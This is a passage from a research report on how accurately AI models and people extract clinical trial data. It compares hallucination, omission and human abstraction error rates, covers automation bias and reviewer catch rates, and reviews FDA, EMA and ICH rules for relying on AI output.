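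Those were two runs of one model, and the errors of two different models would probably overlap less. They would still overlap considerably, because the models learn from much of the same text, including its mistakes, and a fact that is rare in one model's training data is likely to be rare in the other's. An ambiguous note can also cause errors in both. In the prescription benchmark by Somil and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 and Muse Spark 1.2, from different companies, each failed to return usable output for only one of the 200 images. Both failed on the same image, the largest in the set, in all three attempts. This was a formatting failure, not a hallucination, but it shows that one difficult input can cause two unrelated models to fail.

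Comparing two models' answers can expose errors because two wrong models don't always agree. Kalai and colleagues asked ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Llama for the title of Kalai's dissertation. All three were wrong, but they gave three different titles, so a comparison would have exposed the problem. Comparison offers much less protection when few answers are possible. On a yes-or-no question, such as whether a patient meets a criterion, two wrong models always agree. They can also agree when the source contains a tempting wrong answer, like the arrival reading. Measuring how much a second model adds requires running both on the same checked items and counting how often they make the same mistake.

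### Letting the model decline

The last remedy is abstention. The benchmark by Somil and colleagues shows both its value and its cost.

| Model | Fields the model filled in | Fabrications | Share of empty fields wrongly filled | Share of hard-to-read fields left blank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 16,049 | 1,366 | 8.7% | 24.2% |
| GPT-5.6 | 16,722 | 1,771 | 7.4% | 22.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 17,941 | 1,837 | 17.1% | 19.4% |
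| Claude Opus 5 | 18,225 | 2,211 | 20.7% | 19.9% |

Models that filled in more fields also fabricated more. Four models are too few to show a general rule, though, and they rank differently on medicines alone, where GPT-5.6 fabricated the most. Most of the medicine errors were wrong active ingredients, which the prescriptions rarely state. A table linking brand names to ingredients would probably help more with these errors than extra caution would, just as the package inserts helped in Shanghai.

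The models were also not very good at choosing which fields to skip. GPT-5.6 skipped 22% of the hard-to-read fields but also 11% of the clear ones. Clear fields were so much more common that they made up about 85% of the fields it skipped but should have filled in, and the other three models were similar. A sponsor that sent every skipped field to a person would mostly be paying for review of fields that were easy to read.

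Telling a model to decline when unsure isn't enough. The models in the heart registry study had that instruction and still gave far more wrong answers than refusals. A warning in the prompt did cut errors sharply in the planted-error tests, but those tests used planted false details, which are a different problem from a model's own doubtful answers.

A system that refuses most questions can have a perfect error rate and still be useless. According to heise online, the medical model MediPhi accepted none of the false statements in its test because it refused to answer almost everything. Reports on systems that can abstain therefore need to give both the error rate and the share of items answered. A system that answers 95% of items with 1% errors and one that answers 30% with 0.5% errors may both be useful, but the second leaves people with 70% of the work.

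## How often do people make these errors, and do they catch the AI's?

When a system declines an item, a person has to do it, and people make mistakes too. They make few when copying a value from a form, but far more when they have to find the value in a patient's record or a published paper.

### Typing values and reading records

*Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research* (Garza, Williams and colleagues, 2023) pooled results from papers published between 1978 and 2008. It defined the error rate as the number of wrong values divided by the number inspected.

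| Work | What people do | Pooled error rate (95% interval) | Range across studies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medical record abstraction | Find the answers in a patient's record | 6.57% (5.51–7.72%) | 0.70–27.84% |
| Single data entry | One person types values from a completed form | 0.29% (0.24–0.35%) | 0.04–6.50% |
| Double data entry | Two people type the values and a third settles differences | 0.14% (0.08–0.20%) | 0.04–0.33% |

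Most of the difficulty is in choosing which value to record. A typist copies "146" from a box, while an abstractor has to notice that the note contains two readings and know which one the protocol calls for. Optical scanning software, an earlier attempt to automate the typing, had an average error rate of 0.74%, higher than that of one person typing.

Double entry has about half the error rate of single entry, a smaller gain than one might expect. If two typists each got 0.29% of values wrong independently, both would be wrong on fewer than one value in 100,000. Some of the remaining errors could come from bad handwriting that misleads both typists or from wrong decisions by the third person. The two rates also come from different studies, and Garza and colleagues note that counting rules alone can change a rate by a factor of two or more.

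All these figures predate the general switch to web forms, which flag impossible values as people type them and should have reduced errors. But Garza and colleagues suspect that researchers with high error rates were less likely to report them.

Human errors also cluster. *Development of a data collection and management system in West Africa* reports the errors that double entry found at four study sites. At the worst site, 2.12% of values were wrong, an average of about 15 per participant, but 56% of participants had no errors. If the errors had been spread evenly, almost every participant would have had some.

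### Extracting data from papers

Published error rates for systematic reviews look much worse, partly because researchers count errors differently. Mathes, Klaßen and Pieper (2017), in *Frequency of data extraction errors and methods to increase data extraction quality*, found only six relevant studies. One treated any departure from its authors' own review as an error, and got rates of 8% to 42% depending on the outcome and the review. Another found at least one error in half of the reviews it checked. (Mathes and colleagues give the number of reviews in that study as 42 in their text and 34 in a table.)

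A third study rechecked two trials from each of 27 meta-analyses. In 63% of the meta-analyses, the effect in at least one of the two trials was off by more than a tenth of a standard deviation. With the standard deviation of 15 mmHg used earlier, a tenth would be 1.5 mmHg.

The study most like an AI benchmark compared people with different amounts of practice at extraction. They got 24–26% of items wrong, recording inaccurate values for 14–16% and omitting 10–12%. Experience made no significant difference to accuracy, though the beginners were slowest. *Evaluating Data Abstraction Assistant, a novel software application for data abstraction* cites a similar error rate, about 30%, for one person working alone, which includes "any small discrepancy from the reference standard". Many of those errors would not matter. In the study of Cochrane reviews, correcting the errors changed the summary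 results but none of the conclusions.

People may omit less and misstate more than AI does, since most of the AI's errors in the early-2025 extraction benchmark were omissions. This is weak evidence, because the papers and scoring rules were different.

### Screening abstracts

*Error rates of human reviewers during abstract screening in systematic reviews* (Wang, Nayfeh and colleagues, 2020) analysed 25 reviews in which two people had screened every abstract. A reviewer's decision was counted as an error if it conflicted with the final list of included studies. By that definition, 10.76% of decisions were errors, and the average ranged from 5.76% to 21.11% across clinical areas.

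Most of these errors were harmless, and the error rate is not the share of relevant studies that people miss. Two decisions per abstract means about 21.5 errors for every 100 abstracts. Only about 5.5 of the 100 made the final list, and at least one reviewer must have kept each of those, so at most 5.5 of the errors were wrongful exclusions. The rest, roughly three-quarters or more, were abstracts that a reviewer kept but that reviewers ruled out after reading the full paper. Any relevant study that both reviewers rejected is missing from the data, so the error rate doesn't include those mistakes.

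Sensitivity is the better measure. *Characteristics and recovery methods of studies falsely excluded during literature screening* describes a randomised trial in which single reviewers found 86.6% of the relevant studies and pairs found 97.5%. An earlier review summarised in *Increasing the efficiency of study selection for systematic reviews* found that single screeners missed a median of 5% of studies, with a range of 0% to 58%. In one of the evaluations it covers, single screening led to substantially different conclusions in three of six cases.

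### Which human rates to compare with AI

The data-entry rates are a poor comparison for a model that reads clinic notes, because typists work from completed forms. Requiring a 0.14% error rate from such a model would demand far more accuracy than people achieve at the same task. When the source is tidy enough to copy, ordinary software may be the better choice. In *Text data extraction for a prospective, research-focused data mart* (2012), manual double entry of lung-function results produced six errors in 1,100 values, and a conventional program made none.

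Record abstraction is closer to what the models do, but its average error rate of 6.57% covers very different questions and levels of training. The AI's 9% error rate in the heart registry study is close to that average, but the two human abstractors in that study agreed about 98% of the time.

For screening, human and AI sensitivities are comparable if both screen the same abstracts and someone else decides which studies are relevant. Wang and colleagues' 10.76% error rate is not comparable with an AI screener's miss rate. They suggest that an automated tool that matches human error rates may be good enough to replace one of the two reviewers. That would be safe only if the tool wrongly excluded few studies and its human partner did not wrongly exclude the same ones.

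### Staff and AI on the same charts

The randomised comparison mentioned at the start of this report had people and an AI read the same records. Staff reached 76.1% accuracy with AI and 71.5% without it. Ravi Parikh, Likhitha Kolla and colleagues published the comparison in *Nature Communications* in February 2026. *Human-AI teams to improve accuracy and timeliness of oncology trial prescreening*, an interim report from 2024, describes the method. Two research coordinators read charts of lung and colorectal cancer patients in blocks of 20, with or without the AI's annotations. For each chart they filled in 13 items, such as cancer stage, previous treatment and biomarkers (measurable features of a tumour, such as a mutation). Two or three clinicians, who did not know which charts had been annotated, set the reference answers.

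Accuracy was the share of items that matched those answers. If the final analysis used the same 13 items, the gain of 4.6 percentage points is about 0.6 more matching items per chart.

On the first 74 charts, the AI alone scored 63.5%, the coordinators alone 76.7% and the two together 78.7%. Winship Cancer Institute's *Study shows AI can help identify more patients for cancer clinical trials* reports that the AI alone was also less accurate than people in the full study. The AI still improved the coordinators' score, which is possible only if it got some items right that they would have missed.

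The 63.5% result doesn't show what AI can do alone today, because the study ran from August 2023 to July 2024 and its AI combined deep learning with hand-written rules, according to a copy of the registry record at Syfrah (2024). Cleveland Clinic's *AI can unlock EHR data to determine trial eligibility* reports that a language model correctly answered 7,409 of 7,700 questions (96.2%) about 100 patients' charts. Those were different questions about a different disease, so the gap between the two figures doesn't measure progress, but it does show that AI can score above 63.5%. The remaining 36.5% in the earlier study isn't a hallucination rate, because items that the AI left out would also count as mismatches.

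The study included only two coordinators, so it also can't show how much other staff would gain. Before it began, the two agreed on 86% of items, so some questions were hard for trained people too.

The average combines gains on some items with losses on others. In Parikh's summary, reproduced in OncoDaily's *Ravi B. Parikh*, AI raised accuracy on biomarkers from 81% to 91% but lowered it on performance status, a rating of how well a patient manages daily life. Staff who saw the AI's answers did worse than staff who didn't when the AI was badly wrong. When the AI was right but staff were sceptical, the two together did worse than the AI alone.

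It also saved no time. In the interim analysis, the median review took 34 minutes with AI and 44 without, but in the full study both took about 37. Parikh's interpretation is that staff spent less time finding information and more time checking the AI's work. If so, a sponsor that expected faster reviews and set its staffing accordingly would be cutting the checking that made the pair more accurate. (Mendel.ai, an AI company, funded the study. Winship says it had no role in the design or analysis.)

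A person working with a model doesn't always do better than the model alone, though. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written diagnostic cases. Physicians with access to a language model scored 76%, and those without it scored 74%. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it.

### Automation bias

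Automation bias, first described in aviation, is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion and disregard evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, identifies an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues as the clearest on the subject. In it, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves, making the first ten correct to build trust and 12 of the next 40 wrong.

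| Radiologists' experience | Usual accuracy | Accuracy when the suggestion was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced group rated mammograms correctly less than half the time when the AI's suggestion was wrong. These figures may not apply to a sponsor's data team, because rating a mammogram is a judgement, while the team can check an extracted number against a sentence in the source.

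*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify, and that non-specialists and trainees agree with wrong output more often. It also describes a simulation in which wrong AI advice made 223 health professionals less accurate than they were with no advice. Explanations of the AI's reasoning did not reliably help, and sometimes increased trust in wrong recommendations.

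*The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes two forms of automation bias: following bad advice and failing to act because the AI gave no prompt. Wrong exclusions in patient matching lead to the second form. Requiring a person to confirm every match does not prevent this, because wrongly excluded patients are not among the matches.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial with real patients that provides some evidence on the other side. Some physicians received a chatbot's assessment before the consultation. When the researchers used a computer to try to distinguish those physicians' notes from the others', they did little better than chance, so the physicians were probably not copying the assessments wholesale. But the researchers planted no errors, and their test would be unlikely to detect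 a few wrong details that physicians had accepted.

### How many planted errors do reviewers catch?

The best way to measure how well a reviewer catches errors is to plant known errors and count how many the reviewer finds. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* cites a 2025 study by Biro and colleagues, in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors. Garza and colleagues cite better figures from other fields, where human inspection has error rates of 16.4% to 30.0%.

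Both kinds of study may overestimate how well people catch errors in everyday review, because errors are usually rarer in real work. In the mammogram experiment, three in ten of the later suggestions were wrong. A reviewer checking a system with a 1% error rate sees 99 correct values for every wrong one, and each correct value gives the reviewer more reason to trust the next. Laboratory studies of visual search have long found that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. If the same is true of document review, reviewers will miss a larger share of an AI's errors as the AI becomes more accurate.

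Time pressure should make this worse, though the evidence here is thinner. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that reviewers with more work than they can handle keep approving it, sometimes in batches, so the institution keeps running and looks normal from the outside. The paper does not measure this, but it could plausibly happen in a trial, where an approval looks the same in the audit trail whether the reviewer read for ten minutes or two seconds.

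### Does a human in the loop make a system safe?

If an AI system gets 2% of items wrong and reviewers catch 60% of those errors, 0.8% of items are still wrong. On 10,000 items, review would reduce the errors from 200 to 80. The physicians and radiologists in these experiments caught well under 60% of the AI's errors.

Reviewers can also turn right answers into wrong ones. If *e* is the AI's error rate, *c* the share of errors that reviewers catch and correct, and *f* the share of correct values that they spoil, then:

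final error rate = *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

The table applies this to 10,000 values, assuming that reviewers spoil one correct value in 1,000. That rate is a guess.

| AI errors before review | Share caught | AI errors left | Errors reviewers add | Total after review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 200 (2%) | 60% | 80 | 10 | 90 |
| 200 (2%) | 30% | 140 | 10 | 150 |
| 20 (0.2%) | 60% | 8 | 10 | 18 |
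| 20 (0.2%) | 30% | 14 | 10 | 24 |

In the last row, review makes the data slightly worse. This happens whenever (1 − *e*)*f* is larger than *ec*, so reviewers of a more accurate system have to be more careful to avoid making its data worse. A reviewer who only flags problems for someone else to settle would introduce fewer errors than one who edits the database directly.

These totals treat all errors alike. Reviewers will tend to miss the plausible ones, which later checks are also likely to miss. But a 60% overall catch rate could be adequate if reviewers reliably catch the few errors that could hurt someone. A sponsor therefore needs a separate catch rate for serious errors, not just an assurance that a human reviews every output.

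### What people add

Human review is still useful. People know things that are not in the file. A coordinator may remember that one clinic always writes the resting blood pressure second, or can phone the nurse and ask. People are also accountable for their decisions. An investigator who confirms that a participant is eligible has to be able to explain why, which is a reason to check carefully. This accountability helps prevent errors only if the investigator has time to check, and otherwise just gives the sponsor someone to blame.

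People's mistakes were also close to independent in the randomised screening trial. Single reviewers missed 13.4% of relevant studies. If their misses were independent, pairs would miss 1.8%, and pairs actually missed 2.5%. Using the earlier formula for two checkers, that is a correlation of about 0.06, compared with about 0.39 for two runs of one model in the Shanghai prescription study. The tasks were too different for a strict comparison, but the difference supports the usual intuition that a second person is a more independent check than a second run of the same model.

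Human review may help most with omissions. The AI judges in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* could usually tell a sound clinical note from one with added or altered content, but they did little better than chance when a fact was missing. The physicians in Biro and colleagues' study caught omissions about as often as other factual errors, though their catch rate was low for both.

### Designing review to catch more

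One remedy for automation bias is to have reviewers find the answer before they see the AI's. Mathes and colleagues describe a comparison in which two human reviewers who extracted data independently made significantly fewer errors than one whose work a second person verified, but took 49 minutes longer on average. Mathes and colleagues suggest keeping the slower method for critical items such as primary outcomes. If AI replaced one of the two reviewers, the sponsor would still pay for one full human extraction.

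Another option is to send reviewers the items most likely to be wrong, which also makes errors less rare among the items they check. In EviSearch, the trial-extraction system, about one in four of the flagged cells had an error, compared with about one in ten across the whole table. Ahuja and colleagues calculated an accuracy of 95.22% by assuming that reviewers correct every error in the flagged cells. If reviewers corrected only 60% of those errors, accuracy would be about 93.8%.

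Rosenthal (2025) reports a better result for MSK-MATCH, which screens patients for breast cancer trials. On the records of 731 patients, it settled 61.9% of cases and sent the other 38.1% to people, with a combined accuracy of 98.6%. Even if all the errors were in the cases it settled alone, only about 2.3% of those would be wrong. The test was retrospective, so it doesn't show how attentive reviewers would be after months of routine use.

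AI checkers can also help direct a reviewer's attention, especially when several are used together. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI systems. The best system found 71 errors and the worst found 30, but together they found 93. The seven they all missed were omissions. Litvak did not count false alarms, which would take up reviewers' time. *To Err Is Human* (2025) did count them for a single checker of AI research papers. The checker found 60% of 90 planted mistakes, and people confirmed 83% of the problems it reported in another set of papers.

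Checking a note for specific facts finds omissions better than asking "is anything missing?". *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* tested two versions of a method in which a model lists the facts in a consultation, then checks the note for each one. The version that was better at finding omissions caught 36.9% of the incomplete notes and wrongly flagged 6.2% of the complete ones. That is too few caught to rely on, but a human reviewer could work from the same kind of list. For the invented abstract, the list would include the two people who fainted.

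A sponsor can measure how often its reviewers catch errors by planting some in their queue, then removing any they miss before anyone uses the data. If reviewers caught 30 of 50, the catch rate would be 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 45% to 74%. To keep planted errors as rare as real ones, the sponsor would have to spread the 50 over 2,500 items if the system's error rate were 2%, or over 25,000 if it were 0.2%. Planting them more densely would be quicker, but it would probably make reviewers more alert, so the measured catch rate would be too high for any period without planted errors.

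## What do regulators require before AI output can be relied on?

Neither the FDA nor the European Medicines Agency (EMA) has set an error rate below which a sponsor may stop checking AI output. Both ask the sponsor to define what the AI will do, judge how much harm a wrong answer could cause, and provide evidence in proportion to that risk. Most of their publications on the subject are drafts or non-binding advice.

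### The FDA's seven steps

The main American text is the FDA's draft guidance *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (January 2025). It covers AI that produces information or data to support regulatory decisions about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. It describes seven steps for showing that a model is credible, meaning there is enough evidence to trust its performance in a particular context of use. The table applies the steps to the blood-pressure trial, which is not one of the FDA's examples.

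| Step | What the sponsor does | In the blood-pressure trial |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Defines the question the model will help to answer | What was each participant's resting systolic pressure at week 12? |
| 2 | Defines the context of use, including any other evidence | The model reads the clinic note and enters the value, and nobody checks it. |
| 3 | Assesses the model risk | Nothing else supplies the value, and enough wrong values could change the trial's result. |
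| 4 | Plans how to show that the model is credible | Test it on notes from another trial, with a limit on errors fixed in advance. |
| 5 | Carries out the plan | Run the test. |
| 6 | Documents the results and any departures from the plan | Report the error rate with its confidence interval, and explain why some notes were left out. |
| 7 | Decides whether the model is adequate for this use | If it is not, add human review, improve the model or drop the idea. |

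The sponsor defines the task before deciding what error rate is acceptable, because a model that is safe in one role can be dangerous in another. The FDA's examples stop at step 3, so they don't include a sample acceptance criterion.

### Model risk and the FDA's two examples

Model risk has two parts, which the FDA rates separately. Model influence is how much the model's output counts compared with the other evidence used to answer the question. Decision consequence is how severe and how likely the harm from a wrong answer would be. A higher rating on either part raises the model risk.

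The agency's first example is a drug that can cause a life-threatening reaction. In earlier trials, every participant stayed in hospital for 24 hours after a dose. The sponsor now wants to use a model to predict each participant's risk from laboratory values and other characteristics recorded before treatment, and to send low-risk participants home. The prediction alone would determine who goes home, so the model's influence is high. Someone wrongly sent home could have the reaction far from proper treatment, so the consequence of a wrong decision is also high. The FDA therefore rates the model risk as high.

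As in abstract screening, sensitivity would be a better acceptance criterion here than overall accuracy, but there are few cases of rare reactions to test it on. A model that recognised all 20 affected people in a test could still have a true sensitivity of only about 83%.

In the second example, from manufacturing, an AI system uses images to check that every vial of an injectable drug contains the right volume. A wrong volume could lead to a medication error, so the decision consequence is again high. But staff also measure the volume in a representative sample from each batch before they release the batch. This independent test makes the model's influence low, and the FDA rates the overall risk as medium.

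The two ratings differ because the manufacturer lowered the risk by adding evidence that doesn't come from the AI, not because one model is more accurate than the other.

A sponsor might argue that checking a sample of extracted blood pressures does the same, which is reasonable for systematic errors. A faulty filling machine will often affect many vials in a batch, and a model that keeps choosing the arrival reading will affect many participants, so a sample has a good chance of revealing either problem. A sample is much less likely to catch a few dangerous errors scattered among thousands of values. The FDA gives no clinical example of this kind, so it is unclear how much credit it would give a sponsor for sampling.

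In these terms, removing a human reviewer raises the model's influence but doesn't change the decision consequence. The draft doesn't prohibit this, but the sponsor would need stronger evidence to justify it.

### Stricter criteria, but no number

FDA recommends that sponsors set stricter acceptance criteria for high-risk models than for low-risk ones, and describe those criteria in more detail. It does not specify an error rate for any level of risk. Sponsors propose their own criteria, and FDA strongly encourages them to discuss those criteria with the agency before testing begins.

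The guidance understandably sets no single acceptable error rate, since it covers uses from predicting side effects to inspecting vials, and one number could not suit them all. But this means a sponsor can't tell from the published text whether one error in 100 or one in 10,000 would be acceptable for its use. The next section covers ways to work out such a number.

The draft is more specific about testing. The test data should be independent of the data used to develop the model, for example by coming from a different trial or health system. All performance estimates need confidence intervals. The sponsor should report how well the reference method performs.

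If a person will work with the model, the FDA recommends that the sponsor evaluate the two together. The randomised comparison of staff reading cancer patients' charts with and without AI did this. A sponsor that tests only the model and assumes a reviewer will catch its errors has not followed the recommendation. In the experiments described earlier, reviewers missed most of the errors that researchers had planted.

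If the evidence falls short at step 7, the sponsor can add other evidence to reduce the model's influence, test more rigorously, add training data, introduce controls, or change the modelling approach. Otherwise it has to revise or abandon the proposed use. Full human review could serve as a control, so a model that fails the test for autonomous use might still be acceptable as an assistant.

#### A poor fit for language models

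Parts of the draft are better suited to a predictive model that a sponsor trains itself than to a commercial language model. The FDA asks, where applicable, for details such as the learning rate and the pretraining data. A sponsor using a commercial language model usually can't get this information, which makes it hard to show that the test documents weren't in the training data.

*Stakeholders seek clarity in FDA's AI in regulatory decision-making draft guidance* (Al-Faruque, 2025) describes related problems that several organisations raised in their comments on the draft. The Critical Path Institute, a non-profit that works on drug development methods, asked how the FDA would evaluate generative AI. The Biotechnology Innovation Organization (BIO), a trade group, pointed out that sponsors often lack full access to their vendors' models. The drug industry group PhRMA wanted the agency to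 consider different levels of autonomy and to explain how it would assess systems that combine several models, as many of the agents described earlier do.

Updates are another difficulty, because a vendor can replace a language model several times during one long trial. The FDA expects sponsors to monitor models that stay in use and, depending on the size of a change, to repeat some of the testing. A sponsor would therefore need either a fixed version for the whole trial or a plan for retesting each new version.

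### When drafting is exempt

The draft guidance excludes AI used for "operational efficiencies", such as drafting a regulatory submission, but only if the use does not affect patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of a study's results.

That condition is easy to meet when a model corrects grammar, but harder to apply when it decides which findings to mention. Suppose a model drafts a safety summary for the blood-pressure trial and leaves out the two people who fainted. A reviewer who relies on the summary may overlook a risk to future patients, yet one could argue that the study's results are as reliable as before because the trial data are still correct. The FDA advises sponsors to ask early if they are unsure whether a use is covered.

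In a talk reported by Eglovitch, Tala Fakhouri, who worked on AI policy at the FDA before joining the consulting firm Parexel, described regulatory writing as out of scope. Fakhouri sees the harder cases in trial operations, where an AI tool's output may never appear in a submission but FDA inspectors can still examine how the sponsor used it. An agent that decides which data discrepancies to pursue could easily be one of these cases.

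The FDA also does not generally receive a company's procedures for monitoring a drug's safety after it reaches the market, but it can ask for them during an inspection. Using AI doesn't change the company's legal duty to report adverse events.

### Still a draft

The guidance was apparently still a draft in late 2026. FDA's *Newly Added Guidance Documents* lists the drug guidances issued from January to 20 October 2026, and a final version is not among them.

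The FDA's drug centre has added guidance on software assurance for AI systems to its plans for the year, according to Eglovitch (2026) in *CDER plans new guidance on AI, electronic safety report submissions, and more*. The guidance would cover both manufacturing and clinical investigations, so it may address some of the unclear cases in trial operations. However, the centre does not have to follow its list, and it had not published the guidance by 20 October.

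According to RAPS's *FDA to refer to AI as 'super intelligence' going forward*, the FDA has called AI "super intelligence" in its policy documents and on its web pages since November 2026. Anyone looking for the final guidance may need to search for that term.

### Shared principles and the sponsor's responsibility

In January 2026 the two agencies jointly released ten principles, published in Europe as EMA's *Guiding principles of good AI practice in drug development* (2026). Several repeat the main ideas of the FDA's draft, such as defining the context of use and matching validation and oversight to the risk. The eighth principle, the most relevant to human review, calls for assessing the complete system, including how people and the AI interact. The ninth adds scheduled monitoring and periodic re-evaluation.

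None of the ten principles requires a person to check every output, and none includes performance figures. The first is "human-centric by design", but the text under it mentions only ethical and human-centric values. The agencies describe the principles as a foundation for developing good practice, so a sponsor can't show that a system is reliable enough just by citing them.

The EMA had already set out its position in a reflection paper finalised in September 2024. The paper distinguishes uses that put patients at high risk, such as choosing a participant's dose, from uses that have a high impact on regulatory decisions, such as analysing the main results of a late-stage trial. For late-stage trials, the EMA expects the sponsor to freeze the model before using it and does not accept a model that keeps learning during the trial.

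The EMA is stricter than the FDA about some kinds of writing. Its reflection paper calls for close human supervision when companies use AI to draft or translate product information, such as the patient leaflet. The paper warns that language models can produce plausible but wrong or incomplete text, and the EMA expects companies to check that text before submitting it, which is close to requiring full review.

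Good clinical practice, the international standard for running clinical trials, applies whether or not a sponsor uses AI. The latest version, ICH E6(R3), dates from January 2025. A sponsor may pay another company to do part of the work but keeps ultimate responsibility for it, including the protection of participants and the reliability of the data. The sponsor therefore remains ultimately responsible for errors made by a vendor's AI, even if the vendor promised 99% accuracy.

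Under ICH E6(R3), sponsors should also validate computer systems in proportion to the importance of the data they handle. One rule would particularly restrict autonomous agents: a sponsor should not change data that an investigator has entered unless the change is justified and documented and the investigator has agreed to it in advance. An agent that found 158 entered where the note gave a resting pressure of 146 could send the site a query, but it should not correct the entry on its own.

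For safety reports, the most detailed international advice comes from the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS), whose working groups include regulators and drug companies. Its 2025 report on AI in drug safety recommends matching human oversight to the risk of the task. In some arrangements a person approves each output, while in others people monitor the system and step in when necessary. CIOMS therefore does not treat review of each output as always essential, and the second arrangement is close to what this report calls autonomous use.

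The EMA also plans question-and-answer guidance on AI in drug safety, according to notes from a February 2026 meeting (EMA, 2026). The notes also describe a proposed European law, the Biotech Act, that would require the agency to write AI guidance for several areas, including clinical trials.

### A stricter approach in manufacturing

European regulators proposed stricter rules for drug manufacturing in July 2025, when they published a draft of Annex 22, a new part of the EU's rules on good manufacturing practice (GMP). PIC/S, an international network of inspection authorities, also published the draft. Under the draft, generative AI and large language models "should not be used in critical GMP applications", which are those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. In other applications, companies may use language models if qualified staff take responsibility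 for the output.

The draft restricts critical uses to models that don't change during use and always give the same output for the same input. Such models are easier to test because repeating a test gives the same result, but they can still be consistently wrong.

Two other provisions would be useful in clinical research. The first is that a model's acceptance criteria should be at least as high as the performance of the process it replaces. Applying this rule requires sponsors to know how well their existing process performs, and many probably don't know how often their own staff extract a wrong value. Published error rates for record abstraction range from under 1% to almost 28%, so an industry average would be a poor substitute for each sponsor measuring its own.

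This standard can also be too low, because a poor model could pass if the existing process is poor. A sponsor that borrowed the rule would need to apply it separately to serious errors.

Under the second provision, a company that tests a model less thoroughly because a person makes the final decision should monitor that person's performance as it would for any other manual process. It could do so by planting known errors in the reviewer's queue, as described in the previous section.

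#### Will the ban survive?

The EMA received about 1,300 comments on the draft. Many opposed banning a whole technology and favored rules based on the risk of each use, according to GMP Publishing's *European GMP Regulations*. The agency arranged a workshop for 30 June and 1 July 2026 to reassess the exclusion of generative AI, according to GMP Publishing's *Annex 22*.

Drapeau (2026) argues in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP* that language models would struggle to meet the draft's other requirements even if the ban were lifted. For instance, companies would have to prove that their test data were independent, even though they don't know what the model was trained on. The draft also relies on confidence scores, but a language model's probabilities do not reliably show whether a statement is true.

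In February 2026 the EMA expected to publish the final text of Annex 22 by the end of the year. IntuitionLabs' *EU GMP Annex 22* (2026) still described it as a draft on 19 October. The annex would apply to drug manufacturing, so even the final version would not stop a sponsor from using a language model in a clinical trial.

### AIM-NASH, a tool that passed

On 8 December 2025 the FDA qualified its first AI drug development tool, meaning sponsors can use it for a defined purpose without justifying it again in every trial. The tool, AIM-NASH, scores images of liver biopsies for fat, inflammation and scarring in trials for MASH, a severe form of fatty liver disease. Because it returns grades on a fixed scale, it can give a wrong grade but can't invent a study or a patient's history, as a language model can.

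Pathologists remain "fully responsible for final interpretation", according to FDA (2025). They look at the whole image as well as the AI's scores before accepting or rejecting the scores, so this counts as full review in this report.

European regulators had accepted the tool earlier in 2025, and EMA's *Qualification opinion for Artificial Intelligence-Based Measurement of Non-alcoholic Steatohepatitis Histology* (2025) describes the evidence in detail. The opinion provides a rare public example of an acceptance criterion that regulators agreed to.

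To create a reference standard, PathAI, the developer, had two expert pathologists score each biopsy and a third settle their disagreements. It then measured how closely AIM-NASH and individual pathologists each matched those scores, using weighted kappa, which penalises small disagreements less than large ones. The tool would pass if its kappa was higher than the pathologists' or less than 0.1 below it, after allowing for statistical uncertainty. If individual pathologists had a kappa of 0.60, for example, PathAI would need to show that the tool's was above 0.50.

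PathAI justified the margin partly by how much pathologists differ. It compared three pathologists in pairs, and the gap in agreement between the best-matched and worst-matched pairs ranged from 0.08 to 0.18, depending on the feature. A shortfall of 0.1 would therefore be about as large as the difference that might result from choosing different pathologists.

PathAI tested the software both alone, on 607 biopsy samples, and with a pathologist reviewing its scores. With that review, the results for scarring and fat were no worse than those of individual pathologists, within the agreed margin. The results were better for inflammation and swollen liver cells, the features on which pathologists disagree most.

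The EMA also questioned one of PathAI's comparisons with published work. In one study that PathAI cited, pathologists scored the same slides twice, and their two inflammation scores agreed poorly, with a kappa of 0.227. An older study had found 0.60. The agency asked whether the 0.227 result was a worst case, and concluded that comparisons with outside studies were only a rough guide. The objection was sensible, because a weak human benchmark can make almost any tool look good.

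PathAI proposed AIM-NASH as an aid, so neither agency had to decide whether to accept such a tool without a pathologist. A request for autonomous use would have changed the model's influence, and the agencies might then have wanted a narrower margin.

Most language models would have difficulty meeting the terms of the European opinion. The opinion covers only the locked version of AIM-NASH, used with one type of scanner, and a major change may require a new qualification. PathAI sought advice on its plans in 2021 and applied in June 2023, and the EMA's committee adopted the opinion in February 2025. A language model submitted in June 2023 would have been badly out of date by then.

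### The proposed pilot for early trials

The FDA may soon have to consider more autonomous uses. In April 2026 it asked for advice on a proposed pilot in *AI-Enabled Optimization of Early-Phase Clinical Trials Pilot Program; Request for Information* (2026). The pilot would explore whether AI can help sponsors choose doses, monitor safety and decide whether to continue to the next phase. The agency said it would apply the considerations in its 2025 draft guidance.

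Many of the notice's questions were about measurement. The FDA asked which metrics best measure a model's accuracy, how to detect a decline in performance over time, and how to compare AI-supported decisions with traditional ones. These questions suggest that the agency had no unpublished numerical standard ready to apply.

*FDA asked to clarify AI pilot objectives for early-phase clinical trials* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that almost 240 organisations and individuals replied to the FDA about its AI pilot. BIO asked how the FDA would distinguish AI that supports a human decision from AI that makes the decision itself. It also asked whether an AI recommendation about dosing or safety would require a formal change to the protocol, and when sponsors should disclose their use of AI to participants.

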